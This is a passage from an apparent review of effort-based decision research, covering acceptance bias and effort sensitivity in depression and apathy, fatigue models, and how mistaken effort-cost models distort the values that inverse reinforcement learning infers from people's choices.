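Researchers cannot tell from a low acceptance bias why someone is reluctant. Valton and colleagues suggest that depressed people may lack confidence that they can produce the required force, even though the researchers had matched the forces to each person's strength.

Low confidence would lower acceptance bias only if it made every offer less appealing by a similar amount, for example because the person dreads failure itself. If someone expects to succeed only 70% of the time, every apple is worth 30% less to them, which would appear as lower reward sensitivity. If they doubt themselves mainly at high forces, their effort sensitivity would seem higher.

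Tiredness is another possibility, although the groups did not differ in signs of fatigue during the task. A third is that some people find it hard to start any task, however light the work. They would face that difficulty on every squeeze, so they would be less likely to accept each of the 16 offers. Neither study tested this directly. The studies also cannot show that the reluctance is specific to effort, because neither offered rewards with other drawbacks, such as risk.

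People who had recovered from depression also had a low acceptance bias. Valton and colleagues suggest that this low bias may be a lasting trait that makes people vulnerable to depression, or a "scar" that depression leaves behind. The healthy relatives have a higher risk of depression, so a low bias in them would have suggested a vulnerability trait, but their bias was not low. However, they were about 26 on average, past the age at which depression most often begins, so they may have been unusually resilient. Only a study that measures people before they become depressed could show whether the low bias comes first.

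Valton and colleagues found no consistent link between the parameters and particular symptoms. Among the healthy volunteers, people with lower mood had lower reward sensitivity (a correlation of −0.34). Among the never-depressed people in the patient study, the correlation had the opposite sign (0.25).

### Choosing between everyday activities

Deciding whether to do the laundry or go to the park is very different from squeezing a handle for apples. Kim, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort*, studied everyday choices like this in 158 healthy people aged 60 to 90.

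Each participant rated 26 activities on 19 scales, such as how enjoyable the activity was, how hard it was to start and whether they felt they should do it. They then saw the activities in pairs and used a slider to show which one they would be more likely to do in real life. The slider ran from 0 (strong preference for the activity on the left) to 100 (strong preference for the one on the right).

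The ratings fell into three groups, which Kim and colleagues called reward, effort and obligation. The effort score combined ratings of difficulty starting, planning, mental effort and physical effort, among others. All three scores predicted choices. Reward had the most influence, effort slightly less and obligation much less.

Among the 155 people with complete questionnaires, more apathetic people tended to weigh effort more heavily, even after accounting for depression and impulsivity. At an average level of apathy, making an activity one standard deviation more effortful than the alternative moved the slider 10.8 points away from it. For someone one standard deviation above average in apathy, the slider moved 12.5 points, about 15% more.

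Kim and colleagues call the effect selective because they found no significant link between apathy and the weight of reward or obligation. But a link with reward is still possible. The estimated weight on reward fell by 5% for each standard deviation increase in apathy, and the 95% confidence interval extended to a drop of about 14%.

The result for effort is also less certain than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. The statistical model assumed that people with the same questionnaire scores gave effort the same weight, and ignoring differences between individuals usually makes p-values too small. The researchers tried a model that let the weight vary between individuals, but it did not converge. A drift diffusion model, the kind of sequential sampling model described earlier, gave a weaker result, with a 95% interval that included zero.

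When Kim and colleagues analyzed each type of effort rating separately, people with more apathy gave more weight to planning, mental effort and the difficulty of getting started, but not to physical effort. These analyses were exploratory, and ratings of different kinds of effort overlap, but the pattern could help explain why the grip task did not show higher effort sensitivity in depression. The offers varied in the force required, but all took the same planning and effort to start. If people with low motivation mind planning and getting started most, every squeeze would put them off by a similar amount, which would appear as a low acceptance bias.

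The everyday task could not measure acceptance bias, because participants always had to choose one of two activities. A general reluctance to do things could only show up as a preference for restful options, such as "do nothing in particular", over active ones. Restful activities require little effort, so this reluctance could have looked like a heavier weight on effort in the analysis.

People with higher impulsivity scores seemed to give effort less weight (p = 0.051), although they also tended to be slightly more apathetic. Depression scores had no significant effect on any weight. Few participants were very apathetic or depressed, and their choices were hypothetical, so the results may not apply to patients.

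### Pooled results across diagnoses

Pillny, Renz and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Decision Making in Psychopathology*, combined 115 comparisons from 68 studies. The studies included 4,096 healthy people and 3,697 people who had, or were at risk of, schizophrenia or a related disorder, depression or bipolar disorder. The table gives the pooled differences from healthy people in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples (Hedges' g). Negative numbers mean less willingness to make an effort.

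| Group | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | −0.40 | −0.49 to −0.30 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.39 | −0.62 to −0.16 |
| Depression | −0.28 | −0.45 to −0.12 |
| At risk | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.11 |

The figures for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are almost identical, but they come from different sets of studies. In studies that compared diagnoses on the same task, people with schizophrenia worked less than people with bipolar disorder (−0.27) or depression (−0.23).

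The result in at-risk people is some evidence against the idea that reluctance to make an effort comes before depression. However, only some people at risk will develop a disorder, so an early difference in those few might not show up in the group's average. The group also mixed people at risk of psychosis with people who had mild symptoms of low motivation.

Pillny and colleagues also estimated the differences at each level of reward:

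| Group | Low reward | Medium reward | High reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | −0.18 | −0.40 | −0.58 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.01 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Depression | −0.11 | −0.21 | −0.31 |

In schizophrenia, the difference between patients and others in how often they chose the hard option grew significantly with the reward, as it would if patients were less sensitive to reward. In depression, the increase was not significant, which is compatible with a lower acceptance bias. But these figures cannot establish which parameter changed, because few people choose the hard option when the reward is low, so patients have little room to choose it less often than others.

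The pooled studies also differ in whether they included people on medication, which matters for depression because some antidepressants may affect willingness to work. Pillny and colleagues write that none of the studies excluded people taking psychiatric medication, but one of them, by Valton and colleagues, tested only unmedicated people. Most of the other depression studies probably included people on antidepressants.

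### Why the studies name different parameters

Pillny and colleagues reviewed nine modelling studies individually rather than pooling r, c or b, because the meaning of each parameter depends on the model and the task. They concluded that higher effort sensitivity is the best-supported explanation for reduced effort in depression. This conclusion is hard to accept, because only three of the nine studies focused on effort and reward sensitivity in depression, and one of those, by Valton and colleagues, found no change in effort sensitivity. Pillny and colleagues treat the lower acceptance bias in that study as similar to higher effort sensitivity, but the two parameters make different predictions. Mehrhof and Nord, whose study is not among the nine, found lower effort sensitivity in depression.

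Some tasks cannot separate effort sensitivity from a general bias against the hard option. In the most widely used one, the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task, people choose between 30 button presses for $1 and 100 presses for a larger sum. The sum and the chance of receiving it vary, but the extra work is always the same. Suppose the hard option requires 2 more units of effort. An effort sensitivity of 1 and a bias of −2 would together lower the log-odds of choosing it by 4 on every trial, as would an effort sensitivity of 2 with no bias. People with these two profiles will make similar choices, so the analyst's model determines whether their reluctance counts as effort sensitivity or bias.

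Leaving acceptance bias out of a model can create false differences in the other parameters, even when the task varies effort. Suppose a person has r = 1, c = 1 and b = −1, and the offers pair every reward from 1 to 4 with every effort from 1 to 4. A model without b comes closest to this person's log-odds when r is about 0.82 and c is about 1.18. The person then seems to care less about reward and to mind effort more, the pattern Valton and colleagues had predicted for depression, although only their bias is unusual.

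This may have affected the strongest evidence for higher effort sensitivity in depression. Vinckier and colleagues tested 20 people with depression and 15 with bipolar disorder on seven tasks, and both groups were more sensitive to effort than healthy people. Pillny and colleagues list the parameters of the model used in that study as sensitivities to effort, reward and punishment, with no parameter for general bias. Effort sensitivity in these patients was associated with apathy but not with the severity of depression, much as Kim and colleagues found in older adults. The explanation may therefore also differ between apathy and depression, which are distinct but often occur together. The pattern varies even within apathy, since apathetic people with Parkinson's disease mainly refused small rewards.

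Differences between patients with the same diagnosis add to the disagreement. Culbreth and colleagues found higher effort sensitivity in 30 people with schizophrenia. Saleh and colleagues found that both reward and effort influenced choices less than usual in 40 people whose schizophrenia had not responded to treatment. When both sensitivities fall, the cause may be more random choices rather than a change in motivation. In a larger study by Cooper and colleagues, about half of the people with schizophrenia made choices that did not vary systematically with reward or its probability, and these people had more cognitive impairment. An average r or c for the whole group would not accurately describe either these people or the patients whose choices did depend on the offers.

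The kind of effort matters too. Mehrhof and Nord varied the speed and duration of clicking, Valton and colleagues varied grip force, and Kim and colleagues used people's own ratings of daily activities. A demand that stays constant in one task can vary in another, so it can appear as acceptance bias in the first and effort sensitivity in the second. Researchers could test this by keeping the total work the same and varying how many times a person has to stop and start again. If the extra starts especially put off people with a low acceptance bias, then at least part of their bias comes from an aversion to getting started.

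## How stable one person's effort cost is

Most comparisons between patients and healthy people rely on one session per person. High effort sensitivity in that session could be a lasting feature of the person, the result of a tiring hour or a bad week, or an error in the estimate. To find out which, researchers check whether a model can recover known parameters from simulated choices, retest the same people weeks later, and track choices through a session or from day to day.

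### Recovering known parameters

In a recovery test, researchers simulate the behaviour of people with known parameters, then fit the model to the simulated data. Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) did this for two kinds of task in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*.

The first uses written descriptions of rewards, punishments and 24 everyday efforts, such as climbing five flights of stairs or filling in a form. People rate each item, choose between pairs of similar items, and accept or refuse trades, such as an effort for a reward. The model estimates a single hidden value for each item from all of these answers. The average value of the 24 efforts measures how much a person minds effort in general.

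In 1,000 simulated people, the true and recovered averages correlated at 0.89, but the spread, or how much a person's values differ from one effort to another, correlated at only 0.46. The method can therefore identify who minds effort more overall, but it is poor at identifying who minds some efforts much more than others. Removing the noise from the simulated answers raised the correlation for the spread only to a little over 0.5, so more consistent answers would not solve the problem. Jaffré and colleagues attribute it partly to the model's inability to determine the scale of the values.

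In the second task, people squeeze a handgrip as hard as they like for an imaginary payment. The top payment ranges from one cent to €20, and the harder they squeeze, the larger the share they earn. The model's effort cost is

Cost = K_c × (1 + K_f × t/N) × u²

where u is the effort the person makes, t is the number of the trial, and N is the total number of trials. K_c sets the basic cost of effort, and K_f sets how much that cost grows during the session. If K_f is 0.5, the same effort costs about half as much again at the end as at the start.

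The simulations recovered K_c well, with a correlation of about 0.9, but K_f only moderately, at about 0.5. When the data are noisy, an effort cost that is high throughout is hard to distinguish from a lower one that grows. Both correlations come from analyses that used each person's true maximum performance, which is unknown in a real study. Errors in that maximum made the other estimates less accurate, but estimating it along with them avoided much of this loss of accuracy. Fitting a slightly different cost curve from the one that generated the data made little difference to K_c.

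### Testing people again weeks later

Jaffré and colleagues recruited 72 healthy volunteers and tested them twice, four weeks apart. They analysed data from 67 people for the everyday task and 58 for the grip task.

| Measure | Correlation between visits |
|---|---|
| Average value of everyday rewards | 0.70 |
| Average value of everyday punishments | 0.57 |
| Average value of everyday efforts | 0.53 |
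| Weight of money in the grip task | 0.71 |
| Effort cost in the grip task (K_c) | 0.47 |
| Fatigue in the grip task (K_f) | 0.18 |

In both tasks, people's response to reward was more consistent than their response to effort. The samples are too small to be sure, since the data on everyday efforts are compatible with a true correlation from about 0.33 to 0.68.

Estimation error limits how strongly results from two visits can correlate, and the recovery tests let us estimate that limit. If estimates correlate with the truth at 0.89, two visits by people who had not changed should correlate at about 0.89 squared, or 0.79. The observed 0.53 is well below that. For K_f the limit is only about 0.5 squared, or 0.25, so the observed 0.18 is almost no evidence about whether some people consistently tire faster than others.

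The average value of everyday efforts barely changed between visits. In the grip task, the best model allowed each person's effort cost and fatigue to change between visits but kept the weight of money the same. Effort cost apparently rose for some people and fell for others. Jaffré and colleagues note that such changes may be real, for example because someone was more tired on the second visit. But changes in people's effort values did not correlate with changes in their answers to two questionnaires designed to detect everyday fluctuations.

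People who more strongly disliked everyday efforts in one task had only slightly higher effort costs in the other, the grip task. The correlation was −0.18, which was not significant. (It is negative because the model gives unpleasant efforts negative values.) With 58 people, the true correlation could be as strong as about −0.4, but even that would leave most of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. A measure of effort cost can therefore be fairly stable without capturing a general dislike of effort.

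Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues tested 23 students in Mexico City three times, two weeks apart (*Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, 2023). In the effort task, students chose between an imaginary 3,000 pesos for walking 10 to 120 minutes and a smaller sum for walking one minute. The researchers summarised each person's choices by the area under the discount curve.

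| Type of discounting | Correlations between pairs of sessions |
|---|---|
| Effort | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Delay | 0.52 to 0.59 |
| Probability | 0.38 to 0.61 |

If people's preferences had drifted steadily, results from the first and third sessions should have agreed least, but Escobar and colleagues did not find this pattern. With only 23 participants, they could have missed a slow drift. Longer walks also take more time, so part of the stability in effort discounting may come from how people feel about spending time.

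The shape of the group's effort curve was less consistent. In the first two sessions, the power equation fitted the median indifference points about as well as Rachlin's two-constant version of the hyperbolic curve. In the third, the power equation fitted clearly worse, and the ordinary hyperbolic curve fitted about as well as Rachlin's. Results from a single session can therefore be misleading about which equation fits best, even when people's overall willingness to work is fairly stable.

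### From one day to the next

Checking whether someone's willingness to work follows their mood takes more than two visits. In *Day-to-day fluctuations in motivation drive effort-based decision-making*, Hewitt, Norbury and colleagues (2025) followed people on their phones for 15 days. They recruited 155 healthy adults and analysed data from 129. Twice a day, participants reported how motivated, happy and tired they felt. On alternate days they also played a short game, up to eight times in all. In each of its 24 trials, they chose between two routes that paid different numbers of coins, then tapped a button fast enough to travel their chosen route. The required tapping ranged from 20% to 80% of their maximum.

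On days when people felt more motivated than usual, they chose harder routes. For each standard deviation above their own average motivation, the gap in effort between the routes they chose and the ones they rejected grew by 1.39 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 2.26). The gap therefore differs by less than 3 points between a fairly low day and a fairly high one, two standard deviations apart. The link was stronger in more apathetic people. People who did not complete enough of the study tended to be more apathetic, so the average effect may be larger in the wider population.

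Hewitt and colleagues conclude that motivation makes rewards count for more. In their model, reward sensitivity rose with motivation, while the estimated effect on effort sensitivity was too uncertain to interpret. However, the model has no acceptance bias, so a general shift towards harder routes would have to appear in it as a change in sensitivity. Such a shift fits a separate regression better than higher reward sensitivity does. In that regression, motivation made the most difference when the harder route offered only slightly more reward, whereas higher reward sensitivity should make the most difference when the harder route offers much more.

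The timing of the changes does not show whether motivation causes them. Reward sensitivity was related to the motivation people had reported at the previous prompt, but not clearly to the motivation they reported at the next one. The estimates for these two links were 0.10 and 0.04, but their intervals overlap, so the first link may not be stronger.

Tiredness did not predict people's choices once the analysis took motivation into account. The game lasted only about six and a half minutes and was not very strenuous, so tiredness may have had less chance to affect choices than it would in longer sessions of hard work.

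### Fatigue during a session

In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (2021), Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues had 36 people choose 216 times between resting for five seconds for one credit and gripping for five seconds for 6, 8 or 10 credits. The grip required 30%, 39% or 48% of a person's maximum force. In an earlier task, the participants had made similar choices but had to carry out only a tenth of those choices. They chose to work at least 95% of the time in that task for every combination of these rewards and forces.

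When they had to carry out every choice, participants began to refuse some of the same offers. The more effort they had already made, the more often they refused, especially when the offered task was hard. Reward and effort still strongly influenced their choices in the last 27 trials, which is some evidence that boredom had not made those choices more random.

To explain the change, Müller and colleagues proposed two kinds of fatigue that both build up with work. Short rests reduce recoverable fatigue (RF) but leave unrecoverable fatigue (UF) unchanged. Matthews, Pisauro and colleagues (2023), in *Computational mechanisms underlying the dynamics of physical and cognitive fatigue*, give these updating equations:

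After work: RF_new = RF + αE² and UF_new = UF + γE²

After rest: RF_new = RF − θ and UF_new = UF

Both kinds of fatigue then raise the constant l in the parabolic equation, SV = A − lE²:

l = l₀(1 + RF + UF)

Here l₀ is the person's constant when fresh, α and γ set how fast the two kinds of fatigue build up, and θ sets how much fatigue one rest removes.

Suppose someone can earn 6 credits by gripping at half their maximum force, or 1 credit by resting. Let l₀ = 14, α = 0.4, γ = 0.08, θ = 0.2 and β = 2. Each grip then adds 0.10 to recoverable fatigue and 0.02 to unrecoverable fatigue. These invented constants make fatigue build up quickly enough to show in a short example.

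| Point in the session | RF | UF | Effort cost in credits | Value of working | Chance of choosing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 95% |
| After two grips | 0.20 | 0.04 | 4.34 | 1.66 | 79% |
| After four grips | 0.40 | 0.08 | 5.18 | 0.82 | 41% |
| After one rest | 0.20 | 0.08 | 4.48 | 1.52 | 74% |
| After a second rest | 0 | 0.08 | 3.78 | 2.22 | 92% |
| After 40 grips in total and enough rest to clear RF | 0 | 0.80 | 6.30 | −0.30 | 7% |

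Between the first and last rows, the person's l rises from 14 to 25.2, although the underlying constants stay the same. An analyst who fits one l to the whole session will get a value in between. The analyst will also see the person accept an offer early and refuse the same offer later, and may mistake this for choice noise.

In Müller and colleagues' data, the model with both kinds of fatigue predicted choices better than models with one kind or none. *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared people's choices before and after tiring exertion and also found that fatigue raised the subjective cost of effort.

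Matthews and colleagues tested the fatigue model more directly by asking people to rate their fatigue from 0 to 100 after every trial. They analysed data from 57 people who did a gripping task and 40 who did mental arithmetic. The table shows the average change in the rating after one trial.

| Choice | Gripping | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | −1.65 | +0.21 |
| Easiest work | +0.20 | −0.10 |
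| Middle level | +1.06 | +0.31 |
| Hardest work | +2.66 | +0.56 |

For gripping, the ratings followed the model closely, rising more after harder work and falling after rest. The two-part model also best explained ratings and choices together, but there was only modest evidence (a probability of 0.57) that it was the best model for more people than any alternative.

For arithmetic, average fatigue ratings showed little sign of recovery, which may be because the "rest" required people to add six zeros and pick the answer. People got 18% of the sums wrong, and their fatigue rose more after a wrong answer than after a right one, even though they gave the rating before learning the result.

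The best model for arithmetic still included both kinds of fatigue, but only to explain the ratings. In this model, l rises after a mistake, in proportion to the reward the person just missed. People could therefore become less willing to do mental work both because it tires them and because they keep failing at it. The difference between the two tasks may not apply to physical and mental effort in general. Matthews and colleagues gave everyone sums of the same difficulty but matched the grip forces to each person's strength, and people succeeded at the grip task 99% of the time.

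### How much of the difference between people lasts

The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in a measure comes from stable differences between people. The rest comes from changes within people and measurement error.

| Measure | Period | Share from lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| Effort cost in the grip task (Jaffré and colleagues) | Four weeks | 41% |
| Average value of everyday efforts (Jaffré and colleagues) | Four weeks | 53% |
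| Effort discounting for imagined walks (Escobar and colleagues) | Four weeks | 62% |
| How often people chose the harder route (Hewitt and colleagues) | Two weeks | 78% |

These estimates are compatible, since the 95% confidence interval for the walking task alone runs from 38% to 79%. Mehrhof and Nord retested 30 people on their clicking game after about a week and report shares above 40% for every parameter. The share also depends on who takes part, because the same daily fluctuations make up less of the total variation when participants differ more from each other.

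The high figure for the phone game describes people's overall willingness to choose hard routes, which could reflect reward sensitivity or acceptance bias as well as effort cost. The model gave a similar figure, 76%, for effort sensitivity itself. But the model assumes that apathy affects a person's parameters by the same amount in every game, which makes the estimates from different games more alike.

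For everyday efforts, the recovery test gives a rough split of the remaining 47% into estimation error and real change. If two visits by unchanged people would correlate at 0.79, about 21% of the variation is estimation error, which leaves about 26% for real changes over the four weeks. This assumes that real people follow the model as closely as the simulated ones did. If they do not, error accounts for more of the 47%.

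Self-reported motivation explains only a small part of the temporary variation in a person's effort cost. In the phone study, the average effects of motivation and apathy together explained 4% of the variation in choices. A model that also included each person's own baseline and response to motivation explained 80%.

A single session therefore only partly predicts how much someone will mind effort a month later. With a correlation of 0.53, people whose dislike of everyday efforts is one standard deviation above average on the first visit will, on average, be about half a standard deviation above it on the second.

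## Inferring what someone values from the effort they accept

Most of the experiments so far used rewards of known size, such as coins, to measure how much effort lowers a reward's value. If we know how much someone minds effort, we can use the same equations in reverse to estimate how much they value something from the work they accept. A program that infers what people value from what they do is called a preference learner, and the equation it assumes for how effort lowers value is its cost model.

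Machine-learning researchers call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns points to each action in each situation, and the program learns by trial and error to earn the most points. In IRL, the program starts with a record of someone's actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rawat and Rust (2026), explains that economists had separately developed similar methods. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh hills against traffic, distance, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

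Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of IRL. A robot that only has to imitate someone can use any reward function that produces a good imitation, but finding out what the person wants requires the correct reward function.

Either way, the program needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's actions follow from what they value. The simplest is that people always take the best action. Another common one, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better actions more often but make mistakes, especially when the options are close in value. For a single choice between two options, Boltzmann rationality is the logistic choice rule that effort researchers use.

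### Two common cost models

One common cost model gives each step or action a fixed cost. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) use such costs in a gym example, where buying a membership costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards earns 30. If every step has the same cost, the model is linear and additive, so ten steps cost ten times as much as one. It also assigns the same cost to heavy and light steps unless the programmer sets them separately. That conflicts with the handgrip experiments, in which the cost rose at an increasing rate as force increased.

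The other common model penalises squared force. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues studied a robot arm that learns from being pushed. Suppose the arm is carrying a coffee mug too high above a table and the person pushes it down. The robot treats the push as evidence about the person's reward function, which has the form

reward = θ·φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of features of the task, such as the mug's height and tilt, and θ is the list of weights the person puts on them. The robot has to learn θ. The last term is a penalty for pushing. In it, u is the set of turning forces the person applies to the robot's joints, and λ is a positive constant.

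This model squares force, so it has the same accelerating shape as the parabolic curve that described grip choices well. But it uses absolute force, whereas the grip experiments used a percentage of each person's maximum. Suppose two people push equally hard, using 80% of one person's strength and 20% of the other's. If effort lowers a reward's value in proportion to the square of that percentage, the push lowers it 16 times as much for the weaker person. A robot that assumes the same reduction for both people will underestimate how much the weaker one cares about the mug.

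The model also adds up squared force over time, so pushing half as hard for twice as long halves the total penalty. The handgrip experiments do not test this, because every grip lasted equally long. Like a fixed penalty per step, the model's penalty for a given effort is the same whatever the size of the reward. But in most experiments that varied the reward, a given effort took more value from large rewards than from small ones, though not in full proportion.

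### One observation, three values

The choice of curve can change what a preference learner infers from the same behaviour. The worked example in the first section fitted three curves to one person, who valued a reward of 10 at 8 when it required half the maximum effort. The fitted constants were 4 for the linear curve, 0.5 for the hyperbolic and 8 for the parabolic.

Now suppose this person is indifferent between 5 units for no effort and an item of unknown value that requires maximum effort. To find the item's value, A, we set its discounted value equal to 5. The linear equation, A − 4 = 5, gives 9. The hyperbolic equation, A / 1.5 = 5, gives 7.5, and the parabolic equation, A − 8 = 5, gives 13. The table also shows A for the same indifference at lower levels of effort.

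| Effort the item requires | Linear | Hyperbolic | Parabolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of maximum | 6 | 5.63 | 5.5 |
| Half | 7 | 6.25 | 7 |
| Maximum | 9 | 7.5 | 13 |

The answers differ by at most 0.5 at a quarter of maximum effort, but by as much as 5.5 at maximum effort, which is more than the free reward. The curves were fitted to a measurement at half effort, so the answers at maximum effort depend on how each curve continues beyond the data.

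The hyperbolic answer is lower than the other two even at half effort. In the original measurement, an effortful reward of 10 was worth the same as a free reward of 8, but here the free reward is only 5. At this effort, the hyperbolic curve removes a fifth of any reward, while the other two always subtract 2. The learner is therefore extrapolating to unfamiliar rewards as well as to unfamiliar levels of effort.

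These differences can affect what a machine does for someone. Suppose it can bring this person, with no effort on their part, either the unknown item or something they value at 10. If they were indifferent at maximum effort, a machine using the parabolic curve would bring the unknown item, and a machine using either of the other curves would bring the alternative.

A refusal gives the learner only an upper limit on the item's value. If the person turns down the item at maximum effort and takes the 5 units, the hyperbolic curve implies that the item is worth less than 7.5, but on the parabolic curve it could be worth almost 13. A learner that assumes the wrong curve may therefore dismiss things that people would gladly have if they were easier to get.

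### When reluctance looks like effort cost

A learner with the right curve can still confuse effort sensitivity with acceptance bias. Suppose the log-odds of accepting are

b + 0.5A − cE²

where b is acceptance bias and c is effort sensitivity. One person has no bias (b = 0) and strongly dislikes effort (c = 5). Another is reluctant to take on any task (b = −1) but minds effort less (c = 2.2). The table shows how often each accepts an item worth 6.

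| Effort | b = 0, c = 5 | b = −1, c = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 55% |

If the learner only sees offers at an effort of 0.6, it cannot tell these people apart. Suppose it wrongly assumes that the second person is like the first, and uses the second person's choices to estimate what an item is worth to them. The item is always worth 6, but the learner will estimate about 4.1 if getting the item requires an effort of 0.1, and about 8.5 if it requires 0.9. The learner would conclude that this person prefers things that are hard to get.

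Varying the effort required solves the problem. At an effort of 0.9, the first person would accept about 5 of 20 offers and the second about 11, so 20 offers would usually be enough to tell them apart. This matters for people with depression, who had a lower acceptance bias in the two large studies described earlier.

### Why choices do not fix the scale of value

We cannot tell from choices how strongly someone wants things in absolute terms, even with unlimited data. Suppose one person values an item at 3, and the effort required lowers that value by 2. With a choice-rule slope (β) of 1, they accept the offer 73% of the time. Another person values the item at 30, and the effort lowers that value by 20, but their slope is 0.1. They also accept 73% of the time, because the acceptance rate depends only on the slope multiplied by the net value. If the second person's values and effort reductions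 are always ten times as large as the first's, the two will accept every offer equally often. We cannot tell whether the second person feels everything more intensely and chooses more erratically, or is the same as the first.

Jaffré and colleagues point out this problem in their model of everyday rewards, punishments and efforts. Their model has one slope for ratings, another for choices between similar items and a third for accepting or refusing trades. When they simulated people with known slopes, the correlation between recovered and true slopes was 0.91 for ratings, 0.04 for choices between similar items and 0.57 for trades. They therefore treat the slopes only as a way to connect values to answers. Each slope is the same for rewards, punishments and efforts, so if someone dislikes effort unusually strongly compared with how much they like rewards, the model has to represent that difference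 in the values.

Predicting what one person prefers doesn't require knowing the scale of their reward function. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the ranking of all possible plans unchanged. The data can also identify a single price for an effort. If someone needs an extra £3 to climb the stairs, that price is the same on any scale. But if two people both need £3, the climb may still bother one of them more, because £3 may matter more to that person. A machine deciding which of them to help can't settle the question from their choices alone.

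In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes letting choice noise vary between situations, which might suit hard tasks if people choose less consistently in them. Lerner notes that data from one person cannot separate the varying noise from the reward, and suggests combining data from several people who have the same goal but different noise. However, Lerner did not run most of the planned experiments, and people deciding whether a reward is worth the work often do not share the same goal.

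Work and reward can also be hard to separate when they always come together. Suppose someone climbs a hill for the view. The climb might subtract 3 points and the view add 10, or the climb might subtract 1 and the view add 8. The total is 7 either way. Moving points between stages of a plan this way is an example of potential shaping, which adds points for reaching a place and removes the same number for leaving it. Potential shaping does not change the behaviour of someone who always takes the best action, or of someone who is Boltzmann-rational.

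The difference matters if the walker has to choose between a free lift to the top and another free option worth 9. The walker should take the lift if the view is worth 10 but not if it is worth 8. An analyst could rule out the second interpretation by assuming that walking away from the top without looking carries no penalty, since potential shaping would give it a penalty of 2. The analyst could also watch the same person climb different hills for similar views. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining data from several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity.

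### When beliefs and effort explain the same action

A mistaken belief can also look like a dislike of effort. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) examine this in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*. Suppose someone throwing a bean bag keeps landing it short of the target. They may be saving effort, they may think the target is closer than it is, or they may be more worried about throwing too far than about falling short.

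A simplified calculation shows how two of these explanations can lead to the same throw. The target is 4 metres away, but the person expects targets to be at 2 metres. If they give 80% of the weight to what they see and 20% to what they expect, they will aim at 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 metres. Another person judges the distance correctly, but tries to minimise

(r − 4)² + kr²

where r is the distance thrown and k is the weight on effort. The best distance is 4/(1 + k), so if k is 1/9 this person also aims at 3.6 metres.

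Straub and colleagues solve this problem by making the target harder to see on some trials. When people see less clearly, they rely more on what they expect. If the first person now gives equal weight to sight and expectation, they will aim at 3 metres. The second person has no such expectation and still aims at 3.6 metres.

The researchers tested the idea by simulating a person with both a prior belief and a quadratic effort cost. With 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility, they could estimate the belief and the cost fairly precisely. With 90 trials at a single level, the estimates were less certain, and a stronger belief could make up for a weaker effort cost in the fit. Both designs used the same number of trials, so the added precision came from varying the visibility.

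They also fitted seven cost functions to data from real people who had to produce forces of 10 to 160 newtons. For one example participant, the best model combined a penalty for missing the target force with a quadratic effort cost. This agrees with the squared-force model, but it comes from one person who had to do the task anyway, so it does not show what reward would have made the work worthwhile. Different cost functions also led to very different estimates of what this participant expected, so an error in the cost model can distort an inference about beliefs.

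### How much harm a wrong model can do

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred values. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible plans in the same order.

They show that, for the standard behavioural models, even a tiny error about the rate of delay discounting or about what each action leads to can produce a distance of 0.5 or more. Small errors in observing the behaviour can also be serious, because some very different reward functions produce almost identical behaviour.

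Both kinds of model error are likely when people decide whether to work. The work usually comes before the reward, so the learner needs an accurate model of how the person discounts delay, as well as of how likely they think they are to succeed. If they think they will probably fail, a learner that assumes they expect to succeed will underestimate how much they want the reward.

These worst-case theorems show that a large error is possible for some reward functions, but the typical error may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid part of the problem. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced those errors.

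The theorems do not cover effort curves specifically, but the earlier example shows that a wrong curve can change the inferred order of someone's preferences. Suppose the parabolic curve is correct, and a person who values one item at 13 and another at 10 chooses the first at maximum effort and the second at no effort. If the learner applies the hyperbolic curve to both choices, it will estimate the values at 7.5 and 10, which reverses their order. Unlike an error in the overall scale, this would lead a machine to choose the wrong item.

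An error in choice noise, by contrast, does not change the order of the inferred values and costs in the standard Boltzmann model, as long as the learner estimates effort costs along with rewards. If the learner's slope is twice the true one, all the inferred values and costs are half as large. If the learner instead uses a fixed effort penalty, as in Losey and colleagues' equation, the same error can change the order.

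Suppose a person's true slope is 1. They value one item at 3 but it has an effort cost of 2, and they value another at 3.5 with no effort cost. The log-odds of accepting each item over nothing are then 1 and 3.5. A learner that assumes a slope of 2 will infer net values of 0.5 and 1.75. If it also assumes that the effort cost is fixed at 2, it will infer that the person values the first item at 2.5 and the second at 1.75, although the person values the second more.

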